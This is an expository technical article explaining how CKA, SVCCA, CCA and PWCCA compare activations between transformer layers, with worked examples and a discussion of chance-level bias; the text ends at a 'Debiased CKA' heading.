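# Similarity between transformer layers measured with CKA and SVCCA

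## The residual stream and how two layers can be compared

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) score how similar a neural network's internal states are at two of its layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers apply them to transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, to see how much changes from one layer to the next, which layers form groups, and which ones they might remove. Neighbouring layers usually score high, but it is harder to say how much a high score implies, because both methods are designed to ignore certain changes, most importantly a rotation of all the internal states together.

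### The residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each, called its embedding. The model then runs these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token and adds it to the token's current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

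Write h(l) for a token's residual stream as it enters layer l, and f for the computation in that layer (which also draws on the vectors of other tokens, though the notation leaves them out). Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)).

The added part, f(h(l)), is the layer's update. Two vectors can be added only if they have the same number of entries, so this rule requires every layer to have the same width. According to Elhage and colleagues, the width ranges from hundreds of entries in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The shared width, which many older image networks lack, lets a researcher directly compare a token's vector at layer 5 with its vector at layer 20.

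A layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps of the usual design:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))
ĥ(l) = h(l) + a(l)
m(l) = MLP(Norm(ĥ(l)))
h(l+1) = ĥ(l) + m(l)

The update is therefore a(l) + m(l), and anyone who has recorded the stream can recover it by subtracting h(l) from h(l+1). Norm stands for normalization, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size. In this arrangement, which most current text-generating models share, normalization applies only to the copy that goes into the sublayer and never to the stream itself, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. Nothing rescales the stream's vectors, so they tend to get longer with depth,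 and Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. An update of fixed length changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. BERT and some other older models normalize after the addition instead, which rescales the stream at every step.

Modern language models still rely mainly on the plain addition rule, according to *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). However, several models from 2026 use hyper-connections, which replace the single stream with a few parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) uses a version in which each layer takes a weighted mixture of the streams as input and distributes its output among them, while another learned matrix mixes the streams between layers. A token then has several vectors at each depth, so "the state at layer 20" has to be defined before it can be compared with anything. Unless noted otherwise, the measurements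 below come from networks with one stream per token.

### A layer as a cloud of points

To compare two layers, a researcher feeds the model n inputs and records the residual stream vector for each input at both layers. The vectors from one layer, stacked as rows, form an activation matrix with n rows and one column per dimension of the residual stream. The vectors from the other layer form a second matrix, with the same inputs in the same order. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019), which introduced CKA as a measure for neural networks, sets up the comparison this way.

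The matrix describes a cloud of n points. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and a layer placed four inputs at A = (7, 1), B = (3, 1), C = (5, 2) and D = (5, 0). All four vectors point in roughly the same direction because they share a large constant offset of (5, 1), and the cosine of the angle between A and B is 0.98. The offset carries no information about how the inputs differ. Centering removes it by subtracting each column's mean, which moves the center of the cloud to the origin. The points become A = (2, 0), B = (−2, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1), so A and B now point in opposite directions.

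The Gram matrix lists the inner product of every pair of inputs (multiply matching entries, then add up). For the centered cloud it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

This table determines all the lengths, distances and angles in the cloud. For instance, the squared distance from A to B is 4 + 4 − 2 × (−4) = 16, so they lie 4 apart. The table contains no information about the original axes. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so Gram matrices can be compared even between layers of different widths.

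The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. In the example, the horizontal axis is the first component, with 80 percent of the total variance, and the vertical axis is the second, with the other 20 percent. As Kornblith and colleagues note, distances between inputs depend mainly on the large components, so a measure based on distances also gives those components more weight.

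A rotation turns the cloud rigidly about the origin. By convention in this literature, rotations include reflections. A quarter turn sends A to (0, 2), B to (0, −2), C to (−1, 0) and D to (1, 0). Every point moves, but the Gram matrix stays the same.

Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating it, and rotating every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This is a good reason to treat some rotations as meaningless. But that rotation applies to all layers at once, so it doesn't alter the relation between layer 10 and layer 11. A rotation between layers 10 and 11 is a change that the updates made, in coordinates the two layers share. Ignoring rotation is therefore easy to justify for two separately trained models, whose coordinates are unrelated, but more open to argument for two layers of one model.

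### Where the measures come from

The idea of comparing tables of inputs came from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models against brain recordings without having to match each unit of the model to a recorded cell or a small volume of a brain scan. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the researcher computes the matrix of distances between a brain region's or model's responses to a set of stimuli, and then compares the matrices.

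Early work on neural networks instead compared layers using the columns of the activation matrix. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treated each neuron as the vector of its responses to the whole dataset, and a layer as the space that these vectors span. It compared these spaces using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical technique. Two years later, Kornblith and colleagues returned to the rows with CKA, and cited the neuroscience work as an inspiration.

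### Three meanings of "similar"

The direct way to check whether each input's vector has stayed where it was between two layers is to compute the cosine of the angle between its vectors at those layers, then average over all inputs. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, proposed this sample-wise cosine for transformers, after subtracting each layer's mean vector. It requires the layers to have the same width, and they expected it to work because the residual connection should leave little rotation between layers. A value of 1 means that every vector points the same way at both layers, even if its length has changed. After the quarter turn above, the cosine would be 0 for all four inputs.

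CKA measures how well the inputs keep their distances and angles to one another from one layer to the other. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together does not change the score. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine between the two layers' centered Gram matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector. The score describes the whole set of inputs rather than any single input, and adding or removing inputs can change it.

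Two layers can also be compared by whether the same information is available from both through a linear map, that is, through weighted sums of the columns. Suppose a layer stretches the vertical axis of the example fourfold, so that C moves to (0, 4) and D to (0, −4). C and D were the closer pair, but now they are twice as far apart as A and B. Dividing the second column by four undoes the change, so CCA would count the two layers as identical. This standard is looser than CKA's but reasonable for a transformer, because sublayers read the stream through linear projections (setting normalization aside). SVCCA tightens it somewhat by discarding low-variance principal components before computing correlations.

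### Reading a similarity matrix

Comparing every pair of layers in a model with L layers gives L × L scores, which papers usually show as a heatmap with layer numbers along both sides. The diagonal, where each layer is compared with itself, is always 1. All three measures are symmetric, so the half above the diagonal mirrors the half below. The cells just off the diagonal hold the scores of adjacent layers. Each row compares one layer with all the others, and the last row shows how similar the state at each layer is to the final one.

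The most interesting feature of the plot is how the colour fades away from the diagonal. Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S, a small image transformer, on two datasets and plotted the sample-wise cosine for every pair of layers. With ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the plot showed a narrow bright ridge along the diagonal. Similarity fell quickly on either side at all depths, and the vectors of far-apart layers were almost at right angles. With the much smaller CIFAR-10, the ridge covered only the early layers and then widened into a bright square, because the later layers all resembled one another. This pattern is usually called block structure.

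A bright square shows that its layers have high similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the layers in theirs are redundant, but high scores alone don't establish this. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image network that they had made eight times deeper by repeating layers, where more than half of the network closely resembled the last layer. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and found that accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. Their case for redundancy rests on the classifier results as much as on the similarity scores.

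Scores for neighbouring transformer layers cluster near 1, so a colour scale that runs from 0 to 1 can hide real differences, while one that starts at 0.9 makes small differences look large.

### Choices that come before the score

Some patterns in a heatmap come from where the researcher recorded the activations. In a residual image network with 62 layers, Kornblith and colleagues found a regular grid, because activations recorded after an addition resembled one another and activations from inside a block did not. Researchers also have to choose where to record in a transformer. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) records activations after both attention and the MLP, which gives 2L + 2 checkpoints for most models with L layers. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel and adds their outputs together, so it has one checkpoint per layer plus the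 embedding, 29 in all.

The number of inputs matters because small samples make unrelated layers look related. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through sixteen language models, so that every activation matrix had more rows than columns. Even with 10,000 rows and 1,024 columns, they got an average CKA of 0.093 between neighbouring "layers" made of unrelated random numbers.

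A row can represent a single token or the average over a passage, and this choice can change the results substantially. Gahtan and colleagues normally average. They summarize the similarity matrix as one number, the effective depth, which is 1 if all layers score as identical and equals the number of layers if no two are alike. For Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, passage averages gave an effective depth of 2.3. When they used only the second token position of the same passages, it fell below 1.3 for Gemma but rose from 1.15 to about 1.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Neither choice is clearly correct. Averaging blurs the differences between tokens within a passage, while the vector at the second position can reflect at most two tokens, because attention in these models doesn't include later tokens. Scores from papers that made different choices are not directly comparable.

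Finally, the researcher can compare either the accumulated stream or the updates. Gahtan and colleagues chose the stream for their main results because they wanted to know how many distinct states the later layers receive. Someone who wants to know what each layer contributes should subtract its input from its output and compare the resulting updates, because two neighbouring layers can add unrelated vectors to a residual stream with a large norm and barely change it.

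## Canonical correlation analysis and SVCCA

Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936 to relate two sets of measurements of the same subjects. When researchers compare layers, the inputs are the subjects and the columns of each activation matrix are the measurements. CCA finds a weighted sum of one layer's columns and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next most correlated pair whose sums are each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from their own layer, and continues until there are as many pairs as the narrower layer has dimensions. Researchers condense the resulting correlations into one score.

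### The calculation

Nobody has to search for the pairs one at a time. Kornblith and colleagues set out a calculation that gives all of them at once for two activation matrices X and Y:

1. Center both matrices.
2. Whiten each one, which means replacing its columns with uncorrelated columns of length 1 that span the same space. For X the result is Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and Q_Y follows in the same way.
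3. Multiply them to get Q_XᵀQ_Y, a table of the correlations between every whitened column of X and every whitened column of Y. The singular values of this table are the canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1. (Finding them amounts to rotating both whitened sets until each column correlates with at most one column on the other side.)
4. Average the canonical correlations, or their squares, over the dimensions of the narrower layer.

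The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists both the average of the canonical correlations and the average of their squares as standard. The average of the squares is the share of variance in the narrower layer, after whitening, that a linear regression on the other layer explains.

In the earlier example, one layer places four inputs at A = (2, 0), B = (−2, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1) after centering. If a later layer places them at A = (2, 1), B = (−2, 1), C = (0, 0) and D = (0, −2), the two layers' first columns are identical, so they correlate perfectly. The second columns, (0, 0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 0, −2), have a correlation of 0.58. No other two columns correlate, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.58. Their mean is 0.79, and the mean of their squares is 0.67.

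Whitening gives every direction equal weight. In the first layer the horizontal axis has four times the variance of the vertical one, yet both count equally in the average. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, directions with a negligible share of the variance can therefore make up most of the score.

### Why inputs must outnumber dimensions

Suppose a researcher records activations for 500 tokens at two layers with 4,096 dimensions each. After centering, each column is a list of 500 numbers that add up to zero, and at most 499 such lists can be linearly independent. Unless a layer is unusually degenerate, its 4,096 columns span this entire 499-dimensional space. Both layers then span the same space, so every canonical correlation is 1, as it would be for two tables of random numbers of the same size.

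Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank activation matrix the same score once the layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs. Such a map can then turn any of these matrices into any other, so better software can't fix the problem.

CCA scores are also inflated when there are only slightly more inputs than dimensions. With 6,000 tokens, two 4,096-dimensional spaces lie within the same 5,999 dimensions, so they must overlap in at least 2,193. More than half of the canonical correlations are then exactly 1, whatever the layers contain. For unrelated random layers of equal width, the average squared correlation is about the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. At a width of 4,096, the 10,000 passages that Gahtan and colleagues used for CKA would give a CCA score of 0.41 by chance, and reducing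 it to 0.05 would take about 82,000 passages.

### The truncation step in SVCCA

In SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues keep only enough principal components of each matrix to explain 99 percent of its variance, because they found that many low-variance directions in trained networks are mostly noise. When they projected a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier onto the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, the network stayed almost as accurate without retraining.

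They also give an example of what plain CCA misses. A layer with 50 dimensions is compared with two wider layers, each of which has the same 50 dimensions and 150 others. The other 150 are noise in one wide layer and hold useful information in the second. CCA finds the same 50 perfect correlations in both comparisons. If the noise is weak, truncation cuts the first wide layer to about 50 components and leaves the second at 200. SVCCA averages over the smaller set of components, so the score would still be 1 in both cases, and a reader also needs the component counts to see the difference. Truncation does change the score when both layers are noisy. Two 200-dimensional layers that share 50 dimensions and have unrelated noise in the rest score about 0.25 under plain CCA, given plenty of inputs, and close to 1 after truncation.

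The threshold can also make the score jump when a component's share of the variance crosses it. If C and D in the first layer of the example move closer to the center, to (0, 0.21) and (0, −0.21), the vertical component has 1.1 percent of that layer's variance. SVCCA keeps it, and the score against the later layer is still 0.79. At (0, 0.20) and (0, −0.20), its share falls just below 1 percent, so SVCCA drops it. Only the perfectly correlated component is left, and the score rises to 1.

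A layer that keeps few components also tends to score high against one that keeps many, because a small subspace is more likely to lie mostly within a large one. In transformers, a few extremely large activations can account for nearly all of the 99 percent of variance that SVCCA keeps. Even two cells of the same similarity matrix may average over very different numbers of components.

The definition of the threshold is not quite settled either. The formula in the appendix of Raghu and colleagues sums singular values, while variance is proportional to their squares. If a layer has two components with singular values of 10 and 1, the first has 99.01 percent of the variance but only 91 percent of the sum. A 99 percent threshold would therefore keep one component if applied to the variance, but both if applied to the sum.

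SVCCA still needs many inputs after truncation. If two layers each need 300 components to explain 99 percent of their variance and the researcher has only 500 tokens, at least 101 of the 300 correlations automatically equal 1.

### Which linear maps the measures ignore

CCA gives X and Y the same score as XA and YB, for any invertible matrices A and B. The columns of XA span the same space as the columns of X, so whitening either matrix produces the same columns up to a rotation, which doesn't affect the singular values. Rotating a layer's activations, shearing them, or stretching them along some directions therefore doesn't change the score.

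The SVCCA score never changes under rotation or uniform scaling, but it is unaffected by other invertible maps only if truncation keeps the same subspace before and after the map. Moving C and D toward the center multiplied one column by a constant, which is an invertible map. The CCA score stayed at 0.79, but the SVCCA score rose to 1. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this in real networks with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron separately. Batch normalization layers scored slightly below 1 against the layers just before them, because the rescaling had changed which directions made up 99 percent of the variance.

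Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear maps, as CCA does. The argument in favour is that the next layer can undo any such map by adjusting its weights, so the map doesn't change what the network can compute. Kornblith and colleagues object that it does affect training, since gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, which suggests that the scale of a direction is meaningful. In transformer encoders, they recorded activations just after a step that rescales each dimension. CKA showed a checkerboard pattern in which attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers and MLPs resembled other MLPs. CCA scores were identical before and after the rescaling and did not show this pattern.

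### Weighting the correlations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) identified noise differently in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. They selected the 100 directions that had settled most by the middle of training and the 100 that had settled least. The first group remained stable, but the second soon lost its correlation with the layer, so the researchers treated it as noise.

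Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but takes a weighted mean of the canonical correlations instead of a plain one. The weight of a canonical direction is the sum of the absolute inner products between it and the original columns of one layer, so directions that account for more of that layer get more weight. In the four-input example, the weights from the first layer are 2/3 and 1/3, and the score is 0.86. With weights from the later layer, the score is 0.80. PWCCA is therefore not symmetric, and the two halves of a similarity matrix made with it differ unless the researcher averages them. Rotating a layer can also change the weights slightly, because they depend on individual columns.

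To test the method, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 data points, in which some dimensions held a shared signal and the rest held independent noise. As the share of noise grew, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the common structure. PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA fell between the two. The noise was weaker than the signal, which favours both corrections, though Morcos and colleagues argue that this is also true in real networks.

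### What the early studies found

In the best-known early result from SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input reached their final form first during training, except that the very top layers also settled early. They trained a convolutional and a residual image network on CIFAR-10 and compared every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network. They then froze the lower layers one after another during training, which reduced computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

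Evidence from language models is mixed. Morcos and colleagues found the same bottom-up order in LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before transformers. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia for 50 epochs and found that the lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. They suggest that their much larger training set may explain the difference. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) applied CKA to the updates of five Pythia transformers with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that earlier layers converged faster at every size.

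Saphra and Lopez also show that a good SVCCA score can be well below 1. Two of their LSTMs with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights scored at most about 0.64. The two layers within one model were even less similar. These LSTMs have no residual stream, so the second layer replaces the first layer's output instead of adding to it.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, by Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), was the first detailed CCA study of how representations change from layer to layer in transformers. They trained models with six layers and 512 dimensions on English-to-German translation, next-word prediction, and masked language modelling, in which the model restores hidden or replaced words. All the models had the same architecture, training text and starting weights. They measured the change between consecutive layers as one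 minus the PWCCA score, using more than 100,000 tokens, so chance correlations were not a concern.

Each layer of the translation model changed the tokens' vectors less than the layer before, but the two language models showed no such steady decline. Voita and colleagues attribute this to the need to discard information about the input while building a prediction. A separate test supports this explanation for the masked language model, where information about a token's identity faded through the lower layers and returned in the top two. The task also affected the vectors far more than the starting weights did.

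Because PWCCA equals 1 whenever one layer is an invertible linear map of the other, rotation alone can't produce the changes they measured. Some information must have become available through weighted sums of the columns, or stopped being so. In the translation model, the representations of frequent words changed more than those of rare words at every layer.

### SVCCA beside CKA

Researchers now tend to report SVCCA alongside CKA as a check. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) computes both between layers throughout training and calls them complementary.

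SVCCA and CKA can lead to different conclusions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. It compares each layer of the altered model with the same layer of a model retrained without those examples. SVCCA gave a similar profile across layers to CKA, but with smaller differences in the early layers. It also made the altered models look closer to the retrained one, and so made the unlearning look more successful. The paper prefers CKA for this purpose and describes SVCCA as largely superseded for comparing separately trained networks, where CKA is better at matching corresponding layers.

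Scores called SVCCA are not always comparable. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) keeps a fixed 64 or 128 components instead of a share of the variance, which avoids jumps in the number of components but may discard a lot of variance in one layer and little in another. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) keeps the 99 percent rule but replaces the mean with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations. The transform stretches the top of the scale, turning 0.9 into 1.47 and 0.99 into 2.65, so nearly perfect correlations dominate the sum. The sum also grows with the number of components and can go far above 1.

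Agreement between SVCCA and CKA is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026), both depend on the sizes of distances between inputs, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that model width and depth bias both.

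## Centered kernel alignment (CKA)

CKA measures how similar each layer's representations of different inputs are to one another, then compares these similarities between the two layers. Unlike CCA, it takes into account how much the representations vary along each direction. It can also distinguish between layers that have more dimensions than there are inputs, which CCA cannot, although its scores then need a correction.

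### From a test of independence to a similarity score

In 2005 Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a test of whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. It takes two n × n tables, K and L, which list the similarity of every pair of inputs at each layer. The function that computes these similarities is the kernel. The usual estimate is

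HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the centering matrix. The simplest kernel is the inner product, which makes K and L the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. If the columns of X and Y are already centered, H has no effect.

Kornblith and colleagues start from an identity that gives two readings of the numerator:

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

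The left side multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adds up the results, so it is the inner product of the two matrices treated as long vectors. A trace doesn't change when a factor moves from one end of the product to the other, so it also equals tr(YᵀXXᵀY), which is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. These entries are, up to a constant, the covariances between every column of one layer and every column of the other. (The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.)

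HSIC depends on scale: doubling all of one layer's activations quadruples it. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by each layer's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

With the inner product as kernel, this becomes linear CKA, which has two equivalent forms:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Linear CKA can be computed in two equivalent ways. The first is the cosine between the two layers' centered Gram matrices. The second is the squared norm of their cross-covariance matrix divided by the product of the norms of their own covariance matrices. With n inputs and d dimensions per layer, the first needs n × n matrices and the second needs d × d matrices, so which one takes less computation depends on whether n or d is larger.

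The two forms agree on the four-input example from the previous section. The inputs are at A = (2, 0), B = (−2, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1) in the first layer, and at A = (2, 1), B = (−2, 1), C = (0, 0) and D = (0, −2) in the later layer. Multiplying matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adding the products gives 68. In the second form, the only nonzero entries of YᵀX are 8 and 2, and 8² + 2² is also 68. The norms of the Gram matrices are √68 and 10, so CKA is 68 / (10√68) ≈ 0.82.

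Linear CKA is the same as Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951 and the RV coefficient from the 1970s, which statisticians knew long before anyone applied CKA to neural networks.

### How much each principal component counts

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite linear CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, which are proportional to the variance along each of the first layer's principal components, and let uᵢ be the matching eigenvectors, which list each input's position along that component, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the second layer. Then

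CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

In CKA, each pair of components, one from each layer, contributes its squared correlation across the inputs, ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩², multiplied by the product of the two eigenvalues. The mean squared CCA correlation leaves out the eigenvalues. It sums ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² over all pairs and divides by the number of dimensions in the narrower layer.

In the example, the eigenvalues are 8 and 2 at the first layer and 8 and 6 at the later one. The first components match perfectly and contribute 8 × 8 × 1 = 64. The second components have a squared correlation of 1/3 and contribute 2 × 6 × 1/3 = 4. The second components therefore make up 6 percent of the CKA score and a quarter of the CCA score, which is 0.67.

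The difference is greater when only one pair of components matches. With the same eigenvalues, CKA is 0.78 if the first components match perfectly and the second are unrelated, and 0.15 in the reverse case. The mean squared CCA correlation is 0.5 in both cases. CKA can therefore remain high when most of a layer's small components have changed. This matters in transformers because a few directions often hold most of the variance.

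Linear regression falls between CCA and CKA. It weights the components of the layer it predicts by their variance and treats those of the other layer equally. Kornblith and colleagues show that a regularized version of CCA, suitably normalized, equals CCA with no penalty, approaches linear regression with a very large penalty on one layer, and approaches CKA with very large penalties on both. They advise against using intermediate settings for exploration, because the researcher would have to choose the penalties and the score would be harder to interpret.

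### The RBF kernel

CKA also works with other kernels. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the inner product of two inputs with

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues define σ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't affect the score. Rotating the activations doesn't affect it either, because the kernel uses only distances.

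At a bandwidth σ of 0.2 times the median distance, two inputs at the median distance have a kernel value of about 0.000004, so only close neighbours affect the score. The value rises to 0.04 at a bandwidth of 0.4 and 0.46 at 0.8. As σ grows further, the score reflects the overall layout of the inputs, and RBF CKA approaches linear CKA because the exponential becomes nearly linear in the squared distance.

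Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most experiments and used the linear kernel by default, as most later researchers have done. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that linear scores correlated strongly with RBF scores at a bandwidth of 0.2. The two kernels therefore rank pairs of models similarly, but they may still give different results for neighbouring layers of one model.

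### The layer-matching test

CKA became the standard measure largely because of a test that Kornblith and colleagues ran in 2019. They trained ten copies of a network, each from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy. With a good measure, this should usually be the layer at the same depth, so they counted how often it was.

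The first networks were small convolutional image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The second were transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers that alternated between attention and MLP. The researchers recorded the transformers' states for 75,804 tokens at four points in every sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for the convolutional networks and for the transformers at two of those points. One is after the sublayer's output joins the residual stream, and the other is after the step that rescales each dimension of the sublayer's input.

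| Measure | Convolutional | Transformer, residual stream | Transformer, rescaled input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 | 85.3 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 | 83.0 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 | 83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 | 95.6 |
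| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 96.5 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 90.0 | 95.8 |

CKA became well known for its results on convolutional networks. Linear CKA almost always identified the right layer, while most CCA variants did little better than picking one of the nine layers at random, and changing the SVCCA threshold didn't help. Linear HSIC, which lacks CKA's normalization, found the right layer only 22.2 percent of the time, so the normalization was essential.

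The results for transformers were much less clear. In the residual stream, linear CKA, which later became the default version, matched 73.6 percent of sublayers correctly, fewer than plain CCA or PWCCA. RBF CKA did best at a bandwidth of 0.4, but lost more than 20 percentage points when the bandwidth was halved. Linear CKA may have done worse partly because neighbouring states in the residual stream differ by a single update. If much of that update lies in low-variance directions, linear CKA gives it little weight, while CCA counts it fully.

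The test also has a correct answer, unlike a comparison of layers 10 and 11 of one model. The test shows whether a measure can rank the candidates, but not whether a score of 0.95 means that little has changed.

### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Linear CKA between two unrelated sets of random activations is positive and can be large. Suppose two layers have d dimensions each, and their activations on n inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The n diagonal entries of each Gram matrix are the squared lengths of the activation vectors, which are about d. The roughly n² off-diagonal entries are positive or negative, with a typical size of √d.

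When matching entries of the two matrices are multiplied and added, the off-diagonal products mostly cancel. The diagonal products are all positive and add up to about nd². The squared norm of each matrix is about nd² + n²d, so

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 10,000 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, this gives 0.093, the value Gahtan and colleagues measured for random layers. The table shows how the chance level depends on the numbers of inputs and dimensions.

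| Dimensions | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Even a low chance level can matter when many scores are combined. For example, if 32 unrelated layers all have a CKA of 0.093 with one another, the formula for effective depth gives about 8 instead of 32.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined cases with far more dimensions than inputs, which are common in brain recordings. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that also had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. They cite an approximation for unequal widths that gives a chance level of 0.07 for 10 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. The chance level approaches 1 when both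 matrices have many more columns than rows.

They then compared two image networks with brain scans of people who had viewed 720 images. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the images barely lowered the CKA scores. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, shuffling made no difference. Without the shuffled comparison, a researcher could have taken these scores as evidence that the networks and the brain responded to the images in similar ways.

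Real activations have a lower chance level than random ones of the same width, because their variance is unevenly spread across directions. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) relate the chance level to a layer's effective dimension, commonly defined as the square of the summed eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals d if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. For Gaussian data, replacing d in the formula with the effective dimension gives the chance level. With 10,000 inputs, a layer with 4,096 dimensions but an effective dimension of 20 has a chance level of 0.002 instead of 0.29.

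The bias also shrinks as the true similarity rises. For two layers with the same effective dimension and a chance level of c, a true CKA of ρ is measured as about ρ + c(1 − ρ). At c = 0.29, a true value of 0.98 becomes 0.986, while 0.30 becomes 0.50. In a similarity matrix, the bias therefore hardly changes the values near the diagonal but makes those for distant layers too high. All layers of a transformer have the same width, but their effective dimensions can differ, so the bias can vary from row to row.

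The bias has also affected conclusions about whether larger models represent the world more similarly. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared 204 pairs of language and image models on 1,024 captioned images, using representations with up to eight times as many dimensions as inputs. They repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions, then rescaled each score so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores became 0. CKA's correlation with the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. They concluded that much of the apparent convergence came from model size.

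Shi and colleagues dispute this. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers, both for the real pairing and for the shuffled ones, and Shi and colleagues argue that correcting this maximum can remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the trend kept its sign after correction, so the choice of layers can matter as much as the correction for chance.

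### Debiased CKA

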